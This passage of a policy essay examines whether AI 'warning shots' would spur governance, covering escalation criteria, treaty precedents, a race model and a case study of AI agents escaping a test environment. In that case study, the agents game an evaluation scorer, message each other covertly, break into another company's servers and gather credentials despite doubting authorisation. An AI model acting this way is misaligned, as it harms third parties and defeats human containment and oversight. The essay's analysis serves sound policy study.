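Governments could set triggers that apply to every company, such as the international escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues. In their trial of the criteria, they looked for cases where the wording failed.

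The criteria form a flowchart. Analysts first ask whether AI helped cause the incident. They then check for conditions that require immediate escalation and look for earlier incidents with the same root cause to assess the group together. Next they rate the harm on a five-level scale and ask whether it is irreversible or spreading across borders. Of the ten cases in the trial, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response.

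Sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause were the easiest cases. One case that led to escalation was a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool. In the case labelled "strategic misalignment", a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. People who disagree about AI could easily agree on this description, but many would object to the label.

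The flowchart worked less well for harm that builds up slowly. In one case, Grok, an AI system that generates images, produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people without their consent at its peak. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Neither case reached the fourth level of severity in any single category of harm, although regulators treated such harm as severe. Both led to escalation only because analysts had grouped many small incidents together.

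For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger is an abnormal change in the rate. The same kind of trigger could work for contained AI breakouts. Someone who doubts the larger risk and someone who believes in it might disagree about what one breakout means, but still agree that ten times as many as last year calls for an investigation. They would first need reliable counts from every major developer, which nobody has.

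The trial is limited as a test of independence because Gomez and colleagues both wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. A more informative test would have a group of sceptics and a group of worried researchers classify the same ten incidents separately, then count how often they disagreed. The criteria they agreed on would be epistemically independent in practice, and their disagreements would show which words depend on a theory of the risk.

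### Gaming, reinterpreting and rewriting

Companies can evade a trigger by making sure nobody detects that it has been met. Karnofsky warns that a model may seem to lack a capability until someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, so a developer that tests half-heartedly will find less. Gomez and colleagues add that, for most kinds of incident, companies hold almost all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. California's law requires companies to follow their own published frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check. Enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

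The usual reply is to bring in outsiders. Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to succeed in the long run only with qualified external auditors and regulatory backing. California already protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These measures make lying riskier for a company but do much less to address tests it never ran.

A trigger can also be met in public and then explained away. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines what a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a call to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the post, AI models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause as if they had promised to.

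This is a good way to check whether standards have slipped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody signed that commitment in 2020 and it is easy to write a trigger after seeing what happened. A doubter could also say, perhaps sincerely, that they had been imagining a system that deceived people in earnest, not in a contrived test. The post's phrase "what looks like" allows that reading. Both sides would have had less to dispute if someone had written down in 2020 which test the model had to fail and how often.

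Rewriting a trigger is harder to prevent, and is sometimes justified. Karnofsky expected many early tests and protections to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Legislators also revise their triggers, and not always in the companies' favour. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the final law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the bill's clauses on stolen model weights and loss of control became weaker.

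California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Readers can then see whether the company made the change because it learned something or just because it came close to its own limit. The law doesn't stop the company from making the change. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

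Financial penalties for broken promises would go further. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that firms resist precise triggers because vagueness keeps their options open with regulators and competitors. He proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger was met and they did nothing. The bonds would have to be large, since a company that expected to make $5 billion by ignoring a trigger would not stop to save a $1 billion bond.

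Mengesha cites experiments with games about climate change, in which players could avoid a disaster only if they contributed enough money between them. When players did not know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. He thinks cooperation on AI has the same weakness. People may never agree on where the danger begins, but a registry could at least show each of them what the others had promised.

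Some proposals postpone the definition. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have countries stop dangerous training once AI came too close to escaping human control, with government AI safety institutes deciding when that was. One commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) complained that this leaves the crucial detail for later. Another critic asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Health officials and nuclear analysts also interpret general rules case by case, so delegation isn't a fault in itself. But governments would be committing to a very costly response without knowing what would trigger it, which is a lot to ask of a government that doubts the danger.

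Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose doing without a written trigger. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt advanced AI development, and to use it if and when the political will exists. They believe that human extinction is the likely result of continuing as now, but they argue that sceptics also have reasons to want the switch, because the same monitoring and controls would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Governments could build the switch without defining a warning shot, but they would still have to decide when to use it, probably during an emergency and without a prior commitment to bind them.

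## Whether warning events lead to action

Governments often make large decisions in an emergency, but these may have little to do with the danger the emergency exposed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose organisers were mainly in Afghanistan, the United States also invaded Iraq. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this as an example of officials using a shock as an excuse to do what they already wanted.

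People who hope for an AI warning shot usually expect it both to convince doubters that the risk is real and to change what governments and companies do. Either can happen without the other. Nobody doubts that school shootings will keep happening in the United States, but DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, note that these shootings seldom lead to new policy, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Congress already knew that ships spill oil when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, but after that spill legislators ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

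### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a public problem a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three "streams" that usually develop separately: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, including the public mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can push it through.

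Kingdon counted powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thinks this was too broad. His 1997 definition covers sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal possible future harm to it, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. An AI breakout that hurt nobody could qualify if the public learned of it almost as soon as policymakers did.

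Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract. Unlike Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot, Birkland's also covers disasters that changed nothing, so researchers can study those too.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then try to expand the issue or contain it. How much changes depends on the event and on who was already working on the problem.

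Changing policy is harder than getting attention. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event tends not to open a window for policy change, and windows open more often as experience of a problem accumulates. This fits Grace's view that concern grows gradually. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned from a disaster, since many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes.

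Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's 1993 explanation for why policy so often stays the same. They argued that a "policy monopoly" can control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy then barely changes for years, until the monopoly breaks down. AI companies have some of this control, since they often publish the first account of an incident.

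*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test of whether disasters change policy. It covers 85 countries that had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, and compares the floods, storms and other disasters of 2007 to 2011 with how far each country's scores had changed by 2011 to 2015. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and on several measures they improved slightly less. Chile and Japan had suffered similarly by their own historical standards, yet Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

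Governments may rate their own work too highly, and some reforms take longer than eight years. The test is still useful because people who live with floods already believe floods are dangerous. If disasters don't reliably improve policy even when people accept the danger, persuading everyone that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough to get them to act.

### Six crises and their treaties

A limit on advanced AI that covered every leading developer would need several governments to agree, which is harder than passing a law in one country. The crises that people in AI governance most often cite as precedents had very different results.

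| Crisis | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews | The problem looked like an American one |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Talks and substitute chemicals were already under way |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and an existing agency could draft the texts |
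| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | WHO already had regulations to revise |
| Ebola, 2014 | No new treaty | Calls for better coordination produced nothing binding |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Countries disagreed about the virus's origin and put themselves first |

Three of the six warning events led to new treaties. One comparison of these cases, written with AI in mind, identified five conditions that seemed to help: a trusted institution with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution ready to use. The cases were chosen for being well documented, often cited and varied in outcome, so they are not a random sample. With only six cases, five conditions could be made to fit almost any pattern of results. The conditions are more useful as a checklist than for calculating the chance of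 a treaty.

Chernobyl met most of the conditions. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before Moscow admitted the accident. There was little doubt about where the fallout came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted.

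But the two treaties required countries only to warn one another about nuclear accidents and to help afterwards. They did not make any reactor safer, and governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. An AI disaster could likewise lead quickly to an agreement on sharing information but leave the question of limiting AI unresolved for years. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

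### The ozone layer

The ozone treaty went much further, and people often remember it as a response to a shocking discovery. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers resisted broader limits.

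In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on ozone but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The discovery of this ozone hole alarmed the public.

By then most of what a treaty needed was in place. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, had a forum for the talks and spent much of his time brokering compromises. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had been working on substitutes and announced its support for international limits in 1986. Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but his Secretary of State, George Shultz, found the science convincing and backed a strong treaty.

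The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out and allowed members to tighten the limits as they learned more, which they later did. In 1990 members added a fund to help poorer countries comply. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting chemicals, compared with 1990 levels.

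When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In his book *Ozone Diplomacy*, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, played down the hole's role in the talks. It probably still helped by worrying voters, but governments did not wait for it to prove the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. They acted because the first step was affordable and they could revise it. This is practical independence, since a government that doubted the theory could still sign.

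AI lacks one of the advantages that made the phase-out of CFCs possible. A refrigerator cools food about as well with a different gas in it, so manufacturers could give up CFCs and keep selling refrigerators. AI companies expect to profit from the same growing capabilities that people concerned about AI want to limit.

### COVID-19

Researchers disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example, though one accompanied by a great deal of misinformation and political polarisation. DeLeo and colleagues say it doesn't fit the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over weeks and months, and it wasn't confined to one area. They agree that it profoundly affected what Congress and the media discussed, but by early 2021 they saw little sign of lessons that would apply to similar hazards.

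Governments and companies responded to the pandemic itself, most impressively by developing vaccines within a year, but they did much less to prepare for the next one. WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, the United States is not part of it, and countries adopted it without settling the terms for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

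Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks we can learn a lot about AI from this record. In early 2021, he advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) uses gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, to judge how that practice run went.

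Soares thinks banning this research should have been far easier than restraining AI. Few researchers do it, governments pay for much of it, and no large industry depends on it. The world had also just been through a pandemic that killed millions and, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, showed how bad a leak could be. Yet campaigners achieved "approximately nothing", he says. Anyone who expects governments to respond well to an AI warning therefore has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

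Several readers objected that this was a single case. One listed successes, including fixing the Y2K computer bug, securing Soviet nuclear weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, and tracking asteroids. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it surprisingly easy to influence. A third said that an American spending bill lost $30 billion for pandemic preparedness partly because the funding lacked grassroots support, which suggests that the campaign was at fault as well as the government.

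A defender answered that Soares wasn't claiming governments always fail. According to the defender, Soares thinks AI is a harder problem than any government has ever solved, so governments would have to do better than ever before, and the pandemic was the best available test of whether advisers could get them to. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for pessimism depend mostly on the difficulty of AI rather than on COVID-19. If success requires something unprecedented, one more failure adds little to that case. Someone who thinks AI needs only moderate rules can accept everything Soares says about the pandemic and still expect governments to manage.

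In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, Donald Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still reports little or no coordination between countries. The American order came after officials who suspected a laboratory leak had taken office. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was there before the politics were favorable. A warning that seems to have failed may still lead to action once different people come to power, though with AI that might be too late.

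### Why a warning might not slow a race

*Warning shots*, a 2026 post about the same worry, is more hopeful. It argues that governments could act without any disaster, because AI threatens politicians' lives as well as everyone else's. Its best comparison is with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. One reader doubted this, arguing that most people change their minds in response to something visceral rather than abstract predictions.

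Fear of a technology can make people want to restrain it or to control it before a rival does. In the early 1940s, for example, the governments that saw the potential of nuclear weapons tried to build them first.

David Tan, a finance researcher, models the second response. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two sides racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

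Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the system is safe, and I is the leader's investment. D is what each side loses in a disaster, so it appears in both lines.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and goes entirely to the leader, who has to invest 10. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The follower gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so its expected payoff is −200. Deploying has a large expected loss, but it is 70 better than letting the rival deploy. If each side would lose 10,000 in a disaster, the expected payoffs fall to −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70.

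Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, going first is better than following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 262.5. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the first threshold but raises the second to 2,512.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a worse disaster is a reason to wait because a country that holds its fire may avoid the war altogether.

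A warning therefore doesn't change either side's choice if it only persuades them that a disaster would be worse. It can even make them hurry if each believes it is the more careful one, because the worse they think a disaster would be, the more reason they have to go first. Suppose each side gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. If it counts as a loss of 10,000, the advantage is 1,070.

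The same arithmetic can also favor holding back. If an accident in its own laboratory convinces a company that its system has a 70% chance of being safe while its rival's has 80%, the company expects −240 from going first and −200 from following, so it should hold back. A worse disaster would strengthen the case for doing so. The effect of a warning therefore depends heavily on whose system caused it and whether the company responsible believes the accident reveals something about its own standards.

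A warning can also show that disasters are more likely, rather than more severe, than people thought. In the original example, where both sides have the same chance of success, neither would want to go first if that chance were below 10%, but it would be hard to establish a chance that low from one contained incident.

Tan recommends changing the payoffs, such as by making the leader pay an extra penalty if its system proves unsafe. In the example, any penalty above 350 would make following better than leading. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice D would make a private actor's decision match what is best for both sides together, since the disaster hits two sides. Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests taking a deposit beforehand, which the developer would lose if it deployed without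 an independent safety certificate.

The other way is to share the prize. In the example, if the follower were guaranteed more than about 44% of it, neither side would want to go first. Tan also considers letting rivals monitor each other. This would make them race less while both were far from the finish, but near the end it could make them race harder, because a side that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system.

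The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. If both could stay out, each would get 0, much better than −130, and a worse disaster would be a strong reason to stay out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study that Tan discusses, finds that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas this model starts with the race already under way.

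Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that both sides would suffer equally. Neither is obviously true of AI companies, several of which have stayed close together for years. The model includes no voters, regulators or courts. Tan concludes that warning shots will not deter the race unless they are severe enough to bring in penalties or prize-sharing, but many people hope a warning will lead governments to impose exactly these kinds of rules. The model is a good argument against relying on frightened companies to stop by themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether a warning would frighten governments into stopping them.

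### What a successful warning would need

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable AI proposed eight criteria for a warning that would lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, and early enough to leave time for a response. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, it must cause a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more of it, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

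They applied the first seven to several kinds of event and left out the last, which depends on preparation more than on the event. The table summarises their reasoning about two of them.

| Criterion | Pandemic made with AI's help | AI-driven cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Plausible, but the crisis could occupy governments while AI development continued | Plausible, because there are many targets, though AI also helps defenders |
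| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's part in it is surprising |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful, since even a pandemic's natural or laboratory origin can stay unknown | Probably, since AI agents work at a speed that gives them away |
| Backlash | Doubtful, since people would want AI's help against the disease | Doubtful, since people would want AI for defence |

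Past cyberattacks support the point about daily life. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, hackers locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down in response, and drivers across the south-east queued for petrol. Within weeks, the American government ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Because this response was so specific to the event, it is encouraging for cybersecurity but gives less reason to hope that such an attack would lead to limits on AI.

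The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning that gets an appropriate response. Their analysis is strongest on events in which people misuse AI. They left rogue AI systems for later work, although these are what many people mean by a warning shot. A breakout by such a system would be much easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic would.

Like Kokotajlo's definition, the criteria define success by an event's effects, so a hoax could pass if people believed that AI had caused the event. An event that led governments to prepare well for pandemics would fail because it would not restrain AI. The criteria make sense for researchers who start from the view that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone. Someone who doubts that view can't use the criteria to test it, but could still use them to predict which events will lead to restrictions, much as someone who likes nuclear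 power can predict that an accident will hurt the industry.

The requirement of surprise is harder to reconcile with preparation. DeLeo and colleagues find that suddenness makes an event more influential partly because officials can blame chance instead of themselves. But people who have written a trigger and a response in advance have already imagined the event, so if they keep their commitment, they will act without needing to be surprised.

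### Preparing for the window

Others see poor responses in the past as a reason to prepare better. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that if the default response could turn out well or badly, people who work on it beforehand may have a lot of influence. It compares preparing early to deciding partly behind a veil of ignorance, because a company that doesn't yet know whether it or a competitor will be to blame for an incident may agree to a rule that it would resist afterwards. It also accepts that this work carries risks, particularly if it encourages the events it is meant to prepare for.

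Some of the preparation is mental. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes how quickly she reacted when she saw a computer talk. She attributes this to years of thinking about what such an event would mean, which she compares to setting up dominoes. This fits Gwern's claim that people need a theory to see a warning, but it doesn't show that her theory was right. A sceptic who had spent years on different arguments could have reacted just as quickly and drawn the opposite conclusion.

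The response to a warning also depends on technical knowledge. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify probable causes and redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI companies, which usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it. On this view, even a company that took a warning seriously might not know what to fix.

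A warning event that achieves little internationally can still lead to lasting institutions. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but in December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors compared plants and put pressure on the worst. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the institute, though it had not been designed as a model for them.

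A participant in the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests designing AI demonstrations for particular audiences, such as politicians or military leaders. Each audience would agree beforehand that a successful demonstration would mean something had to be done. As with an if-then commitment, people could agree to this even if they doubted the demonstration would succeed.

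Preparation of this kind can shorten the time between an event and a usable proposal, which matters if policy windows close as quickly as Kingdon thought. It can't create political will or remove the incentive to race. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a reader returned to *Preparing for a warning shot* and wrote that the AI safety community might have been in a better position if more people had read it.

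## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Others thought it was an ordinary security failure that the press had exaggerated. Both sides could read the same two long reports, so the breach is a good case for testing how much people who disagree about AI risk can agree on.

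### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An unreleased research model powered most of the agents. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without access to the internet.

Starting on 8 July, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

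On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and a 91-page independent analysis came out the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

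Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

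The direct harm was small, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

The breach also had precursors. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board and get onto the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to agents doing much the same during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response had not understood that agents were communicating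 with one another. As at Davis-Besse, people had seen the problem, but what they knew did not reach those who could have acted on it.

The breach complicates Gwern's claim that people need a theory of the danger to see a warning. OpenAI had such a theory and, as California's attorney general later pointed out, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Its staff still watched agents break out of their limits and let the test run. A theory may be necessary, but the people on call also needed a rule for which observations should stop a test.

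### What people made of it

Nearly everyone accepted that the agents had got into another company's systems and that no human had told them to. The readings differ in which other facts they rely on.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argued from the escape itself. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain one this capable. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes him alongside Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who thinks people should prepare for a world in which even the best containment isn't good enough. Both assume that models' abilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to confine them.

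Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, based her argument on the test environment's connection to a service for downloading software, which meant it was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect computers from the internet. By that standard, OpenAI had left a way out of the environment, and the agents used it.

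In his question, Hobbhahn assumes that OpenAI could not contain the model, but the facts Khlaaf cites show only that it did not. Better containment should stop the breakouts if Khlaaf is right, but only slow them down if Hobbhahn is. According to California's lawsuit, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot, even though the company had already tightened its security. If that is true, it is mild evidence for Hobbhahn, though Khlaaf could answer that OpenAI had restricted the agent's outside connection without removing it.

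The sharpest criticism of the alarmed reading came in October, in Higgins's (2026) *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. Higgins argues that journalists and researchers uncritically accepted a story that suits the AI industry by making its products look immensely powerful. Higgins describes the agents as badly restricted software that followed a logical path to an outside server, and argues that OpenAI had either permitted the access or built its guardrails poorly.

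OpenAI admits that its guardrails failed, which explains how the agents got through but not why they tried. To explain why, OpenAI points to its own training, in which models had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them and had been rewarded for it. That is also a logical path, and it is roughly what people who worry about misalignment have in mind. Higgins and the people he criticises may agree more about the mechanism than their terms suggest.

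He seems to be wrong in writing that the agents coordinated with each other "as they were instructed to do", because OpenAI and the outside investigators both report that these agents were meant to be isolated. He has better reason to distrust an account that comes mostly from the company, since OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined and could redact what they wrote. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the analysis lists what the agreement left out, including how well the safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had gone. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

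Part of the dispute is about wording. Higgins objects to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, who wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". The investigators found similar but less dramatic behaviour. One agent took over work from the agent that had started the message board, and while active it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Others volunteered to end their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. Whether to call the first a leader and the others kamikazes depends on how much intention the reader attributes to a language model, a question that people in the Bing thread could not settle in 2023.

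Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That should reassure anyone who was afraid of malice, but it will not reassure anyone who fears a system that does damage because it pursues its task without regard for anything else.

Other readings are about who should answer for the breach. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, whom Higgins quotes, worries that the people who build and deploy these systems hide behind them when something goes wrong. Someone could share this worry whether they think extinction is likely or find the idea absurd, because it involves no prediction about what more capable agents will do.

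When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, safety restrictions on closed AI models stopped them from processing the hacking material, so the company had to use an open model. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, presented the episode at a conference in Helsinki in November as showing how quickly AI cyber threats are developing and why defenders need open models. His lesson fits neither camp. Many people who fear catastrophe want fewer powerful open models, so the same breach could push policy in opposite directions.

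### Applying the four kinds of definition

The breach clearly meets Carlsmith's definition, which depends on features of the event. His examples include breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources, and the agents did both. OpenAI also found that some of them had stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The agents' behaviour would count even if they were only trying to pass a test, because Carlsmith is concerned with power as a means to other ends. His definition also requires that people correct the problem. OpenAI quarantined the research model, but later escapes, if California describes them accurately, suggest that it had not corrected the tendency.

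Definitions that require mass harm exclude the breach just as clearly. It was nothing like a global catastrophe, so it doesn't meet the definition in the EA Forum's entry or AISafety.info's narrow sense. Once people have chosen a definition, they can decide whether the breach qualifies without first deciding how dangerous advanced AI is.

The breach is close to proof that OpenAI's containment was inadequate, and it is strong evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. It bears less directly on the risk conclusion, and how far it supports that conclusion depends on how much more likely the breach would be if advanced AI were dangerous than if it were safe.

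A doubter can point to many unusual conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, removed safeguards and given them tasks they could not complete. When OpenAI later tested a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also says the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. On these facts, a careless enough laboratory could easily cause a breach like this one even in a safe world.

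Other facts are harder to explain as carelessness. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. One hesitated over running code on a real company's system, then went ahead because another agent had posted a message telling it to. But a few agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was probably unauthorised, and Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The July agents were not much like the patient, concealing systems that Carlsmith and Kokotajlo worry about.

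How much the breach taught someone also depended on what they already knew. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it felt like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but related incidents had been happening inside for some time. METR had already documented dozens of comparable cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Someone who had read about those cases should have changed their mind less in July, because they had mostly done so already.

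OpenAI's own statement describes the breach as a sign that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and does not mention extinction. An event can warn only of something other than itself, and Booth reports that observers called this the first real loss-of-control incident. So for someone who fears agents that attack companies, the July breach was an instance of the danger, and it was a warning shot only for those who fear something larger. OpenAI doesn't specify how much larger, so someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a thousand could agree with the whole statement.

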